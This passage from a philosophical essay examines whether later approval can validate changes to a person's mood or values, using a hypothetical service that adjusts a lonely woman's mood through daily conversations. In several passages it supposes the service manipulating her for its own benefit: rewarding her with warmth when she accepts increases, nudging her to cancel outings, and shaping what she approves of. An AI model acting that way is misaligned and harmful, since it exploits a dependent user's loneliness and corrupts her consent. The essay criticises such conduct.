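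Chwang answers the traveller case by separating consent from gratitude. A person can consent to going to a restaurant she doesn't like the idea of, and she can be glad of something without ever consenting to it. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a scorpion has just crawled into the bag. You may be glad he threw it and still want him to pay for it. For Chwang, consenting means not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to complain or be compensated, and a person can do that after an event as easily as before. For example, a graduate student once cited Chwang's unpublished draft and asked permission afterwards. Chwang didn't want the draft cited, but didn't mind.

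Given this distinction, a judge would do better to ask Joan whether she objects to how the service obtained her agreement than whether she is glad. She could be delighted with her mood and still think the service should have told her that her prescriptions were safe. If she knows how it obtained her agreement and says she has no complaint, she has consented afterwards in Chwang's sense. But Chwang also suggests that this attitude may be a kind of forgiveness, and people forgive wrongs. If Joan is forgiving the service, her forgiveness settles her own grievance but does not make what the service did permissible or entitle it to treat the next client the same way.

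The most troubling objection concerns a man who has sex with women who refuse, because he has good reason to think they will approve afterwards. Chwang mainly replies that sex needs special rules, under which a refusal usually outweighs consent given at another time, just as yesterday's consent does not permit sex with someone who refuses today. Chwang also says the man was arguably permitted to go ahead if the woman truly does not mind afterwards, which many readers will take as a reason to reject the theory. If intimate matters have their own rules, there is a strong case for applying the same protection to changes to someone's mood or brain. Later approval would then not excuse a modifier who had overridden a refusal.

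Joan did not refuse, but her case shows where the comparison with advance consent fails. Someone who brainwashes a patient into agreeing to an operation performs two acts, the brainwashing and the operation, and we can condemn the first separately. But when the act itself changes a person's outlook, it can produce the very consent it needs. Advance consent cannot be produced by the act it permits, because it comes first. A modifier who needs consent beforehand therefore has to persuade the unaltered person, while one who is allowed to rely on later consent only has to make the alteration strong enough to produce it.

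### Excluding approval that the modifier produced

Phipps-Morgan (2012), in the student thesis *Autonomy and Paternalism*, writes that Carter does not count later consent if the interference itself caused it. Carter also rules out consent that someone obtained by brainwashing, by keeping back facts that matter to the decision, or by tampering with what the subject wants or believes. In her own master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism*, Carter (1974) had already excluded consent gained by "warping" the subject's preferences.

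Taken literally, a rule against counting any approval that the interference caused would exclude too much. A severely depressed woman might refuse treatment because she is certain that nothing can help her. If doctors treat her against her will and she recovers, she may thank them. The treatment would have caused her gratitude by relieving the hopelessness that made her refuse. Defenders of later consent would most like to count this kind of approval, but the rule would exclude it.

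A ban on warping is narrower, but applying it takes a theory of manipulation that distinguishes warped preferences from recoveries or improvements. Carter can exclude the mad scientist who brainwashes passers-by because everyone already agrees that he warps their preferences. People would disagree about whether the service had warped Joan's preferences, and the ban would not help them settle it.

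Carter could try to avoid the problem by calling a preference warped if the person would have rejected it beforehand. This can work for an adult with settled values, but then the earlier judgment decides the matter and the later consent adds nothing. Chwang proposes instead that consent fails when its cause bypasses the person's rational faculties, though he admits to leaving the acceptable causes "nebulous". Bypassing cannot be the whole answer, because an antidepressant works without giving the patient a reason to feel better, yet a doctor who prescribes one is not brainwashing the patient. Chwang also thinks a person's opinion before brainwashing should count for more than her opinion after it. He acknowledges that this does not help with children, who had no earlier opinion, but it does apply to Joan, who had one.

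A judge can apply one part of Carter's exclusion without a theory of manipulation, by giving Joan the relevant information and seeing whether she still approves. She may not know that the service benefits when she stays, or that it never settled what would happen to her prescriptions if she refused. If she is less pleased once she hears this, her earlier approval depended on ignorance. If she is just as pleased, ignorance of these facts doesn't explain her approval, but the service could still have distorted what she cares about.

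In *Monstrous Impersonation*, Pope (2005) argues that attempts to justify overriding competent people by their consent tend to be either incoherent or without moral force, and that the few successful ones ultimately rely on the benefit to the person. Pope would have policymakers weigh that benefit openly. In *Weak Paternalism*, published on the Victorian Web, C. L. Ten argues that the officer was right to stop the man at the bridge even if the man later condemns him, provided nobody knew at the time that he would object. His condemnation does, however, make it wrong to stop him again. Joan's present attitude likewise bears much more directly on whether the service may continue than on whether it was entitled to begin.

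### Judging from before or from after

A separate dispute concerns whether a changed trait is really the person's own. Schermer follows the philosophers David DeGrazia, Jan-Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel in relying on the person's judgment after the change. The person must identify with her new traits, know how they came about and approve of how they came about, and nobody may have forced or secretly manipulated her into them. Under these conditions, the choices she makes from her new outlook are autonomous. Schermer thinks it would be reassuring if the person had also approved in advance, but does not require it. On this view, the woman whose happy settings Denys switched off could have autonomously wanted them back. Schermer notes that Merkel and other colleagues had elsewhere taken the opposite position, that a personality change is authentic only if the patient approves of it beforehand.

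The two views conflict less if they answer different questions. Approval in advance matters most to a judge asking whether the modifier was entitled to start, and approval afterwards to someone deciding whether to respect what the altered person wants now. Even if the service had no right to give Joan her present life, she may have every right to insist on keeping it.

If only advance approval could make a trait someone's own, people could never come to own a change they had not foreseen, such as the confidence that surprised some patients under brain stimulation. That is hard to accept, because people grow in unforeseen ways all the time. The retrospective view also has a problem, because knowing where an attitude came from does not remove its influence. Joan can know that the service lifts her mood each day and see nothing wrong with this, because it has lifted her mood. Requiring her to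 know the source of her attitude protects her only if that knowledge can still bother her.

Work on dementia suggests how to weigh this approval. Franklin-Hall's *Remaining True to Ourselves* (2024) describes Mr Amato, who walks around his care home half-dressed and does not seem to mind, though he once thought privacy and propriety essential to a dignified life. Rebecca Dresser holds that such former values no longer bear on a patient's interests if he can't care about them. Ronald Dworkin holds that they still do, but only if the patient can no longer form a view of his life as a whole, and Agnieszka Jaworska that they do only if he can no longer care about anything.

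Franklin-Hall considers each value separately. If Mr Amato can still understand what he used to value and why, he has revised his view, and the new one stands. If he can't, he hasn't revised his view, and the old value remains his last real judgment on the matter. In another case, Ms Bell happily gives away family heirlooms. When her daughter reminds her how much they used to mean to her, she tends to make a joke and change the subject.

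Franklin-Hall is writing about what is good for people rather than about consent, but the same test would help with Joan. Suppose she no longer cares about running her own affairs, and someone asks why it used to matter to her. If she can state her old reasons fairly and explain why they no longer persuade her, she seems to have changed her mind. If she can't think why she ever cared, her old value still deserves some weight. The test would miss a subtler change, in which she remembers every reason and the service has altered only how much each one moves her.

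Davies (2017), in *Paternalism and Evaluative Shift*, gives a future self more authority than most philosophers do. He imagines a young person who would accept large losses in old age for small gains now. He thinks others may prevent her from ruining her old age, because she will probably value things differently by then. The usual objection, that it is arrogant for others to claim to know her values better than she does, is then much weaker, because they are protecting values she does not hold yet.

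The young person will grow old whatever anyone does, so the older woman with her different values will have to live with the result, whereas the contented Joan exists only because the service made her. Davies's argument gives people a reason to look after a later self who will exist anyway, but not a reason to create one.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

Before she agreed, Joan might have reasoned that she should go ahead because she would be glad afterwards. People often reason well in this way, for instance when they make themselves go for a run. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, explains how such a prediction can be true and still be a bad reason. A girl who has a baby at fourteen will probably come to love her son and be glad that she had him, even though it would have been better to wait until she was older. Her attachment to him makes it reasonable for her to prefer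 the life that contains him, but it does not show that she chose well at fourteen.

Harman's explanation does not involve anyone lying to the girl or tampering with her mind. A judge can therefore accept that Joan's gladness is sincere, well informed and reasonable, and still doubt that she should have agreed. Joan may have grown attached to her new routines, or to the daily conversations as they now are.

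The same attachment affects what people tell others. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, defends a woman's reliance on what parents say about parenthood, but considers the objection that parents may be unreliable witnesses because they are glad their children exist.

A prediction that Joan will be glad of the change is also weak support for it if she would have been just as glad without it, as in Pugh's case of the altered children. If she had declined and gradually found some company nearby, she might now be pleased about that.

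Sunstein, a legal scholar, has long defended "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented, arguing that they make people better off "as judged by themselves". In a 2019 paper with that phrase in its title, he and Paul considered what happens when an intervention changes the preferences people judge by. A person may reject the result beforehand and welcome it afterwards, and the standard does not determine which judgment is right. Joan's service could truthfully report that she is better off as judged by herself even if it had made her indifferent to everything she once loved.

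The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined an extreme change in his own desires. He is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would remove all these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The new desires are easy to satisfy, so over his lifetime he would get more of what he wanted. If a good life consists only of satisfying one's desires, he should take the pill, but most people find it very hard to believe that he should.

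The problem remains even when the new pleasures are of high quality. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* changes the example so that the pill gives Arneson a passion for reading science, but he would still be abandoning Sam. The essay argues that if he prefers to honour his present attachments, the pill would be worse for him however happy it made him, because the attitudes in favour of the pill would exist only if he took it, and he does them no injustice by refusing.

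*Change Your Desires to Fit the World* makes a similar point with Faith, who can become an astronaut or take a pill and become a pilot. She would want whichever career she had. If only her total welfare counts, and welfare is getting what she wants at the time, she has as much reason to take the pill as to become an astronaut. One way to avoid this result is to define her good by what she would now want if she could foresee and fully imagine every outcome, which returns authority to her present self. But Paul argued that some changes have outcomes nobody can fully imagine.

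Joan had been unhappy for decades, while Arneson already had a full and happy life before his pill. Someone who is suffering may badly want to become a person who isn't. Joan wanted to feel better before the service offered anything, so relieving her unhappiness satisfies a wish she already had. The objection to the pill still applies to anything else the service changed along the way.

### Giving each self a weight

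Perhaps both Joans should have some authority. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person whose values will change should combine the scores her different selves give each option, weighting each self. The numbers below are invented, and each score is out of 10.

| Who is judging | Staying the same | Changing |
|---|---|---|
| Present Joan | 6 | 3 |
| Altered Joan, after a moderate change | 4 | 9 |
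| Altered Joan, after a thorough change | 0 | 10 |

Let *w* be the weight on present Joan, which leaves 1 − *w* for altered Joan. For the moderate change:

- Staying scores 6*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 2*w*.
- Changing scores 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*.

Changing scores higher than staying when 9 − 6*w* is greater than 4 + 2*w*, or when *w* is below 5/8. For the thorough change, staying scores 6*w* and changing scores 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10 − 7*w*, so changing scores higher when *w* is below 10/13, or about 0.77.

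Suppose present Joan has a weight of 0.7. The moderate change loses by 4.8 to 5.4, but the thorough one wins by 5.1 to 4.2. Present Joan doesn't like the thorough change any better, and it wins only because the service has produced an altered Joan who despises her old life and adores the new one.

Present Joan would probably dislike the thorough change more than the moderate one, but her stronger dislike may not make it harder to approve. If she scored it at 0 instead of 3, changing would still win whenever her weight was below 5/8, the same threshold as for the moderate change. In general, changing wins when present Joan's weight, *w*, is less than *g*/(*g* + *l*), where *g* is how much altered Joan prefers the change and *l* is how much present Joan prefers to stay as she is. The modifier can increase *g* by rewriting the person more completely, which makes the change easier to approve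 unless the present self has all the weight.

Giving the present self all the weight would let Davies's young person ruin her old age. A better rule might count a later self fully if she will exist anyway, and give little or no weight to preferences that only the modifier's change would create. Another rule could reduce a self's weight as she becomes less like the present one, but the reduction would have to be steep. With the invented scores, staying would win only if altered Joan's weight after the thorough change fell below 3/13, about 0.23.

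The calculation also assumes that a 9 from altered Joan means the same as a 9 from present Joan, which may be false if the service has made her readier to give everything a high score. Some philosophers would say that attitudes so different cannot be compared. If they are right, Arneson observes, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for a friend who swallowed Arneson's pill by accident, yet most friends would be appalled.

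### What patients say after compulsory treatment

The best real-world evidence about later approval comes from psychiatric patients treated without their consent. Some psychiatrists have defended such treatment partly by arguing that patients will thank them for it. Three studies from 2009 and 2010 tested this claim.

Stefan Priebe and colleagues followed 1,570 people admitted involuntarily to hospitals in England. They interviewed half of them within the first week, and about half of those again a year later. Of those interviewed at one year, 40% thought their admission had been justified. In a second study, Priebe and colleagues interviewed 2,326 involuntary patients in 11 European countries, 1,809 of them again after one month and 1,613 after three months. Depending on the country, 39% to 71% thought after one month that the admission had been right, and 46% to 86% thought so after three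 months.

The English figure counts against Dworkin's wager, since most of the patients who answered did not come to welcome their admission. But the researchers reached only about a quarter of the original group at a year. If every missing patient had thought the admission unjustified, the true approval rate would be about 10%, and if every one had approved, it would be about 85%. Both extremes are unlikely, but people who are angry with a hospital may be less willing to talk to its researchers. The European study lost fewer people, about three in ten by the third month. The differences between countries suggest that approval depends on whom each system detains and how, so a doctor cannot assume that a patient will be grateful.

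Gareth Owen and colleagues studied 115 psychiatric inpatients who lacked the capacity to decide about treatment when admitted, and asked for their views after a month. Among those who had regained capacity, 83% approved of the decisions others had made for them, though the group was small and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 93%. Patients who had regained capacity were more likely to approve than those who had not. Patients treated under legal compulsion approved about as often as the others.

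Owen's result is the most encouraging one for relying on later approval, because it links approval to recovered judgment and not just to improved mood. But doctors who assess capacity usually check whether the patient appreciates her illness. Someone who still insists that she was never ill is therefore less likely to count as having recovered capacity, and she is also unlikely to approve of her treatment. Many patients also still depended on the services they were judging, as Joan does. The patients in the study had lost an ability that treatment could restore, and nobody has shown that this was true of Joan.

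### When approval is evidence

A person's approval is evidence that a change served her well only if she would have been less likely to approve had it served her badly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge initially thinks the service was equally likely to have respected or disregarded what Joan cared about. If 90% of people would be glad in the first case and 30% in the second, Joan's gladness raises the probability that the service respected what she cared about from 50% to 75%.

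A lifted mood makes people more likely to be glad of a change, whether or not it was good for them. If 95% of people were glad after a good change and 80% were glad after a bad one, a person's gladness would raise the chance that the change was good for her only from 50% to about 54%. If the alteration made 95% of people glad whatever else it did to them, her gladness would be no evidence that it was good for her, even though she would be sincere. Users' approval ratings of AI conversations have the same weakness if the conversations have shaped what the users like.

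A judge who gives little weight to Joan's thanks should still take a complaint from her seriously. With approval rates of 95% and 80%, 5% of people would be unhappy if the service had respected their values, and 20% if it had overridden them. A complaint from Joan would therefore raise the chance that the service had overridden her values from 50% to 80%.

The weight of the person's approval also depends on what she is approving. She can reliably report how her days feel, including whether she sleeps better and whether the conversations still interest her. If she expected the change to make her numb and it didn't, her report corrects that forecast. Her approval is much weaker evidence about whether she should have kept a value that the service may have removed.

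Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, draws a useful distinction, although he is writing about what people would have agreed to, not what they approve of later. A doctor may give an unconscious patient a blood transfusion because the patient would surely have consented. One objection is that this hypothetical consent adds nothing, since the patient's reasons for consenting, such as wanting to go on living, already justify the transfusion. Enoch replies that autonomy includes both sovereignty, which is having the final say over one's own life, and non-alienation, which is living in keeping with one's deep commitments. Only actual consent can respect sovereignty, but hypothetical consent can sometimes respect non-alienation.

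Joan's later approval can show that she is at home in her present life, which is worth a great deal to her, but not that she had the final say when the service began. If the service also replaced the commitments she judges her life by, her feeling at home is weak evidence of whether that life suits the woman she was when she agreed.

Joan's remark that she is glad is weak evidence because she made it in a raised mood, while she still depended on the service, and because it covered all the changes at once. It would be stronger evidence if she told someone else which changes she liked and which she would undo, and if people who knew her before recognised her reasons.

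## Telling treatment from manipulation

We can't tell from Joan's thanks whether the service helped her or steered her, so we have to look at what it did. Doctors raise people's moods every day without wronging them, but a cult that raised a recruit's mood to keep her would wrong her badly. The difference could lie in the modifier's purpose, whether the person ends up better off, or how the change comes about.

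### Relieving a disorder

People who sort changes by purpose usually separate treatment, which relieves or cures a disorder, from enhancement, which improves a person beyond what good health requires. Denys relied on this distinction when he switched off the settings that made his patient happy. Schermer also quotes a draft professional code that would permit psychiatric brain stimulation only to restore normal function and relieve suffering.

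Schermer compares the boundary between treatment and enhancement to dusk, which is hard to time even though day and night are clearly different. Chemotherapy is treatment and cosmetic surgery is enhancement, but growth hormone for a short child could be either. Much depends on how health is defined. Christopher Boorse and Norman Daniels define it as normal functioning for the species, so making a patient happy while her compulsions continue falls outside medicine. Lennart Nordenfelt considers people completely healthy if their physical and mental state lets them achieve their vital goals in accepted circumstances. Happiness could easily be a vital goal, but so could becoming an accomplished high-jumper, and an athlete who never managed it would then be unhealthy. The World Health Organization defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, so almost any improvement counts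 as treatment.

Joan's low mood is a borderline case. If a doctor would diagnose long-standing depression, lifting it is treatment on any of these definitions. If she simply has a gloomy temperament, lifting it is enhancement for Boorse and possibly treatment for the others. The service never checked which it was. Even if she did have depression, adjustments that kept raising her mood after it had lifted would be hard to call treatment.

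Schermer doesn't think the label decides what a doctor may do. The goals of medicine change, and a committee of the American Academy of Neurology has accepted some enhancement of healthy brains as permissible, though outside medicine's core goals. Schermer prefers to limit doctors because their skills are scarce and sick people need them more, and because doctors have no training in advising people on how to live. Lack of training is a stronger objection to Joan's service, which can renew a prescription but has no obvious expertise in how content a woman should be with living alone.

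Purpose is an even weaker test for manipulation. The staff in Iowa who injected inmates with a drug that made them vomit called it treatment. A cheerful man who buys a drug to be livelier at parties, knowing exactly what it does, is enhancing himself without anyone manipulating him. A medical purpose does have one practical advantage, because a disorder gives the modifier a target and a place to stop. A doctor treating depression can say what recovery would look like, but a request to "raise my contentment and keep adjusting it" has no such end point.

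### Contentment that has only a cause

Perhaps a change counts as treatment if it makes the person's life better. Schermer sets out three kinds of theory about what that means. On objective theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. On preference theories, a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants, or would want if she were well informed. On mental state theories, only her experience matters, so Joan is better off if she feels better.

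Robert Nozick attacked theories of the last kind by imagining an experience machine that connects to the brain and gives a person any experiences she likes for the rest of her life. He thought people would refuse to plug in because they want to actually do things, be a certain kind of person, and live in contact with reality. Unlike the machine, a brain stimulator supplies a good mood without the illusion of having achieved anything, and Schermer suspects this may make the objection stronger.

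People might also refuse the machine because they are attached to their current lives, but this reason would carry less weight with someone who has been unhappy for decades. Joan would also stay in the real world, with the same kitchen and the same bills, and only her mood would improve.

The remaining worry is about what Joan's mood responds to. Schermer suggests that happiness is meaningful only if it is a reasonable reaction to a person's circumstances, so that it has a reason and not merely a cause. If a neighbour started visiting Joan, the visits would give her a reason to be content, whereas an electrical current would make her content without giving her anything to be content about.

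The philosopher L. W. Sumner gives the person's own view more authority. He equates well-being with authentic happiness, which requires that a person judges her life to be going well, experiences it as satisfying, knows its true conditions, and judges it by her own values. Schermer applies this to Denys's patient. Once the patient understood that the device was causing her mood and that her compulsions still restricted her as much as before, she would probably conclude that the device had not improved her life. But she might still want the device if the only alternative was to see her life realistically and be miserable. Schermer asks whether it would be paternalistic to make her go on suffering because her doctor thought the happiness not valuable enough.

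Antidepressants further complicate the contrast between reasons and causes, because a low mood can also lack a reason. A severely depressed man may feel nothing when his daughter visits. If a drug enables him to enjoy her next visit, the drug caused the change, but his daughter is the reason he is pleased. His contentment now fits his life better than his low mood did. Asking only where a mood came from is therefore a mistake.

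A judge can check whether Joan's mood now drops when a friend dies or when nobody rings for a fortnight. If it does, the change has left her able to react to her life, and may have improved that ability. If she stays equally content whatever happens, the service has disconnected her mood from her circumstances. A system that held her mood at a fixed level would do this even if she had chosen the level herself.

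But people can benefit from being manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a woman, Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Her friend Irving manipulates her into staying away. He may be justified on balance, but it would have been better to help her some other way, which suggests that his method was objectionable even though it did her good. Massimo Renzo's explanation is that Irving makes Tonya's happiness his goal but does not treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

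### An honest offer under each account of manipulation

Philosophers agree on many examples of manipulation, such as guilt trips, but disagree about what the examples have in common. Their accounts are easier to compare using a simpler case than Joan's. Suppose the service had instead offered her a pill, told her truthfully what it does to mood and how often it changes what people want, and promised that everything else would continue if she refused. Suppose also that she had thought it over for a week and accepted.

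On one account, manipulation *bypasses reason*. This fits the tablet badly, because Joan reasoned about taking it, and it bypassed her reasoning only when it changed her mood. The account is also hard to state. If bypassing reason means avoiding deliberation completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then nagging and guilt trips don't count as manipulation. If it means influencing someone other than by giving reasons, then frightening pictures on cigarette packets, dressing well for an interview and every anaesthetic do count. The idea can still help a judge assess Joan's later decisions. If she stops looking for company because the tablet has dulled her wish for it, the tablet has changed a choice without giving her a reason to change it.

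Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as *hidden influence*, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. By this definition the tablet isn't manipulative, since Joan knows what she is taking. Her service's daily adjustments are a less clear case. She knows in general that it lifts her mood, but on a given day she can't tell whether she feels warmly towards it because it treated her kindly or because it lifted her mood.

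*Trickery* accounts widen the idea of deception. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. On this account, the same honestly offered tablet could be manipulative for one person and not for another. If Joan's life is reasonably good and her low mood made it look hopeless, the tablet brings her feelings closer to the facts. If she is lonely and badly served, it takes them further away. Philosophers also disagree about who sets the ideal. Claudia Mills looks at whether the manipulator knows the reasons on offer are bad, so a service that sincerely believed Joan ought to be happy alone would not be manipulating her. Jason Hanna looks at whether the reasons really are bad, so a sincere service could still be manipulating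 her.

Other philosophers emphasise pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because his doctor will plainly be upset if he doesn't. He isn't convinced and could refuse, but refusing would be awkward. Joel Rudinow defines manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a weakness, and thinks pressure is manipulative only when it is aimed at a supposed weakness. The service's promise removes most of the pressure from the tablet. But if the service chose to make the offer at the end of a weekend when nobody had phoned her, it would be playing on her loneliness, even though every word of the offer was true.

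For Michael Klenk, a manipulator uses a method of influence without caring whether it shows the other person why she should do, think or feel what he wants. Klenk first called this fault carelessness, but renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* because readers pictured lazy people, when many manipulators plan with great care. The tablet passes this test if the service wrote its explanation to help Joan decide, and fails if the service tried twenty explanations and kept whichever one most people said yes to, even if that one happened to be accurate.

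None of these definitions covers every example, and Shlomo Cohen argues that none could. He sees manipulation as a cluster of features that come in degrees, including getting inside someone's head, exploiting vulnerabilities, concealing the influence and producing effects the person does not want. The cluster also covers much harmless behaviour, such as soothing a nervous guest, so calling something manipulation would not by itself show that anyone had done wrong. On his account, the tablet has one feature to a high degree, getting inside Joan's head, but few of the others. This is the most useful account for a judge because it focuses on the particular features of the influence. Anne Barnhill argues differently but gives similar practical advice, recommending that people ask which feature prompted the complaint and whether that sort of influence is a problem.

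### Openly offered and still manipulative

Two examples in Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* suggest that Joan's acceptance of an open offer does not rule out manipulation. In one, from Barnhill, a father who thinks New York is dangerous tells his daughter all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there, and she cancels her trip out of guilt. In the other, from Moti Gorin, a man is competing for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, making no secret that he wants her to relapse. She can see what he is doing, as can anyone in the office, but she relapses after a stressful event.

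The alcoholic's rival does not need to hide anything, because the alcoholic can know his weakness is being exploited and still give in to it. Loneliness can be exploited in the same way. Joan might see that the service saves its warmest conversation for the days when she accepts an increase, and still be unable to do without the warmth. A court could call this conduct undue influence.

An open intervention can also be manipulative if it goes beyond what the person accepted. Joan agreed to a change in mood. If the service uses her improved mood as an opportunity to suggest that she cancel her outings, it has disclosed only one of the two ways it is influencing her.

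Any daily conversation affects a person's mood, so the service can't avoid influencing Joan, but nothing forces it to choose the effects that suit its own interests. The service might still defend itself by saying that influence is unavoidable, as defenders of nudges do about choices that somebody has to present somehow. For example, a surgeon must describe an operation by either its 90% survival rate or its 10% death rate, and patients are more likely to accept it when they hear the survival rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds to this defense with the example of a crowded subway train, on which passengers inevitably bump into each other. A man on his way to a job interview takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. He could have avoided that bump, even though some bumping was inevitable.

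It might also say that nobody there meant to manipulate her. Marcia Baron thinks manipulation requires only that a person aim to get their way and be reckless about how, and that they may be unaware of this aim. Kate Manne goes further and suggests people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. If they are right, the designers' good intentions reduce their blame but don't show that Joan wasn't manipulated.

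Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation is a separate wrong. She argues that when it is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right. With a pill or an implant, that right is easy to identify: Joan has a claim against interference with her body, so the question is again whether she validly waived it. It is harder to name the right that a conversation infringes when it contains no lies or threats, which may be why people find manipulation by conversation so hard to define.

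### When a new preference is one's own

Joan now prefers quiet evenings to company. If that preference is really hers, others should respect it, and it can support her consent to further adjustments. But if it belongs in some sense to the service, her consent rests on a preference the service supplied.

Harry Frankfurt argues that a desire is a person's own if she endorses it, meaning that she wholeheartedly wants to have it. An addict who hates his craving is at odds with the desire that moves him, but if he embraced the craving, it would be his own. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Frankfurt's further claim that how a person came to have a desire makes no difference as long as it fits with the rest of her psychology. Frankfurt was writing about moral responsibility, but many philosophers also apply the idea to autonomy.

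Mele replies with stories about implanted values. In one, a woman has worked for years to make herself exceptionally kind. Overnight and without her consent, someone replaces her values with those of a ruthless killer, and in the morning she acts on them. The killer had no reservations about his values, so now she has none either. On Frankfurt's account, she acts on desires that are fully her own. Mele thinks it is easy to feel that she is not responsible, although some readers may reject that verdict in the end. Endorsement therefore cannot serve as a safeguard, because anyone who can implant a preference can implant approval of it at the same time.

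John Christman therefore adds that a preference is a person's own only if she would not have resisted how it developed, had she paid attention, and only if nothing was impairing her ability to reflect. DeGrazia requires that her identification with the preference not come mainly from influences she would find alienating on careful reflection. The kind woman would have been horrified by the process, so both versions protect her, but only if her original self does the reflecting. The altered woman may reflect calmly and intelligently and conclude that the operation was the best thing that ever happened to her. Christman could say that the implant has impaired her reflection, but he would then need to explain what is wrong with her reasoning other than where its premises came from.

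Mele's own requirement is narrower. Roughly, a person is not responsible for an action if four things are true:

1. For years her values ruled out even wanting to do it.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation that she did not consent to, and was not responsible for, suddenly and radically changed them.
4. The new values leave her unable to choose otherwise, or any ability to do so comes only from values that the manipulation gave her.

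This condition rules out one kind of history but does not require everyone to have a particular kind. Mele avoids the stronger requirement because of imaginary beings such as Athena, who comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs and values and can discard any of them at will. If Athena is possible, she might be responsible for the first thing she does, although she has no past. Mele also describes Phil, a kind man who has long believed on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief, and the next morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does. It is hard to deny Phil credit for this work. Likewise, the kindness is Joan's own if she takes soup to a sick neighbour in her improved mood.

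Mele's condition gives Joan little protection when applied to the service, though, because it covers only sudden changes and hers was gradual. The condition also excludes changes the person consented to, so a judge who used it to decide whether her consent was valid would be assuming the answer.

Philosophers who think history matters usually object to changes that bypass a person's capacities to assess, endorse and sustain her values. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* discusses another possible objection, that the person is subject to another agent's will. If a small stroke left Joan as contented as the service did, only the first objection would apply, because the change would bypass her judgment without anyone steering her. Both apply to the service, so someone judging the case can be concerned without choosing between them.

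### Values that explain the change

Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, think a person's true self consists of the values and rational beliefs that fit together and last. They are trying to avoid relying on a fixed true self or on endorsement at a single moment. On their account, a person can change a great deal and remain herself, provided the change makes sense to her in light of something she valued before and still values. In *A Christmas Carol*, the ghosts persuade Scrooge to stop being a miser by showing him that he will die alone and despised, which works because he already disliked that prospect.

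Drugs and electrical stimulation can change people without giving them reasons to change, but Pugh and colleagues think that earlier consent can make such a direct change intelligible. A woman with anorexia who has deep brain stimulation because she wants to stop wanting to be thin can understand her new attitude to her weight as what she hoped for, even if she has no idea how the stimulation produced it. But someone whose antidepressant lifts her mood without relieving her apathy or sense of worthlessness may find the new mood alien.

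Pugh and colleagues also worry more about changes to values than to traits. They describe a 70-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became hypersexual under stimulation and was dismayed by urges he could not control. His values had survived, so he could weigh the unwanted urges against the relief of his symptoms. Apathy, which doctors have also seen after such surgery, is more worrying. A patient who no longer cares about anything may not care about the apathy either, and may ask to continue stimulation for that reason. They would give that request much less weight, especially if it conflicted with what the patient said off stimulation.

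This account separates the changes in Joan well. Her improved mood is intelligible because she had wanted to feel better for decades. If she has also stopped caring who manages her money, nothing she valued earlier explains that, unless she always found managing it a burden.

One weakness of the account, which Pugh and colleagues concede, is that a person with two coherent but competing sets of values has no neutral standpoint from which to choose between them. They reject Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill's suggestion that doctors should then favour the values most people find reasonable, because it could let doctors impose a popular view of the good life and call it the patient's true self. Their account also permits a person's values to drift slowly. They compare a changing person to sailors who rebuild a raft at sea, replacing some planks while standing on others, and they accept that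 all the planks may eventually be replaced. Gandhi takes his first pill so that he can give money to charity, which he still values afterwards, so the step makes sense to him. A modifier that worked slowly could replace a person's whole outlook in this way, with a sensible explanation for each change.

### Preferences formed under pressure

Joan's taste for quiet evenings may be older than the service. After years with few visitors, she could have learned not to want company. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one formed by adjusting to pressure or a lack of options. The standard example is Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

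Adjusting is often sensible. Schermer thinks people who fit their goals to an illness can still own those goals, since a standard that ruled this out would be too high. The danger in Joan's case is that the service can speed up her adjustment, and benefit from it, by removing the dissatisfaction that might have led her to go out and find friends.

In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the APA, Richard Pettigrew asks why some preferences formed under unjust pressure can support consent and others can't. In one example, a man offers a visitor an ornament because he always wants other people to have what they would like. He became that way because his family punished him whenever he sought anything for himself. The preference is genuine and he endorses it, and generosity is usually admirable. Pettigrew still thinks the visitor does something wrong by taking the ornament,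 though less wrong than taking it after a threat. In another example, a seriously ill patient consents to an operation that may cure or kill her because everyone around her has taught her that only productive lives are worth anything. Her consent also seems less than fully effective.

Pettigrew contrasts them with Holt, who has never wanted children and agrees to have one only because society and a partner make childlessness so unpleasant. Raising the child changes Holt's mind, and imaginative games that once seemed dull now seem like a way to bond. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt then agrees to have a second child, the consent is fully effective, even though unjust pressure led to the preference behind it.

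He explains the difference by how much room each process leaves the person to decide. The man with the ornament learned to want what would keep him safe. The patient may have had room to think, but she lacked alternative ideas to consider. Holt came to value parenthood by paying close attention to a child, and nobody dictated the conclusion.

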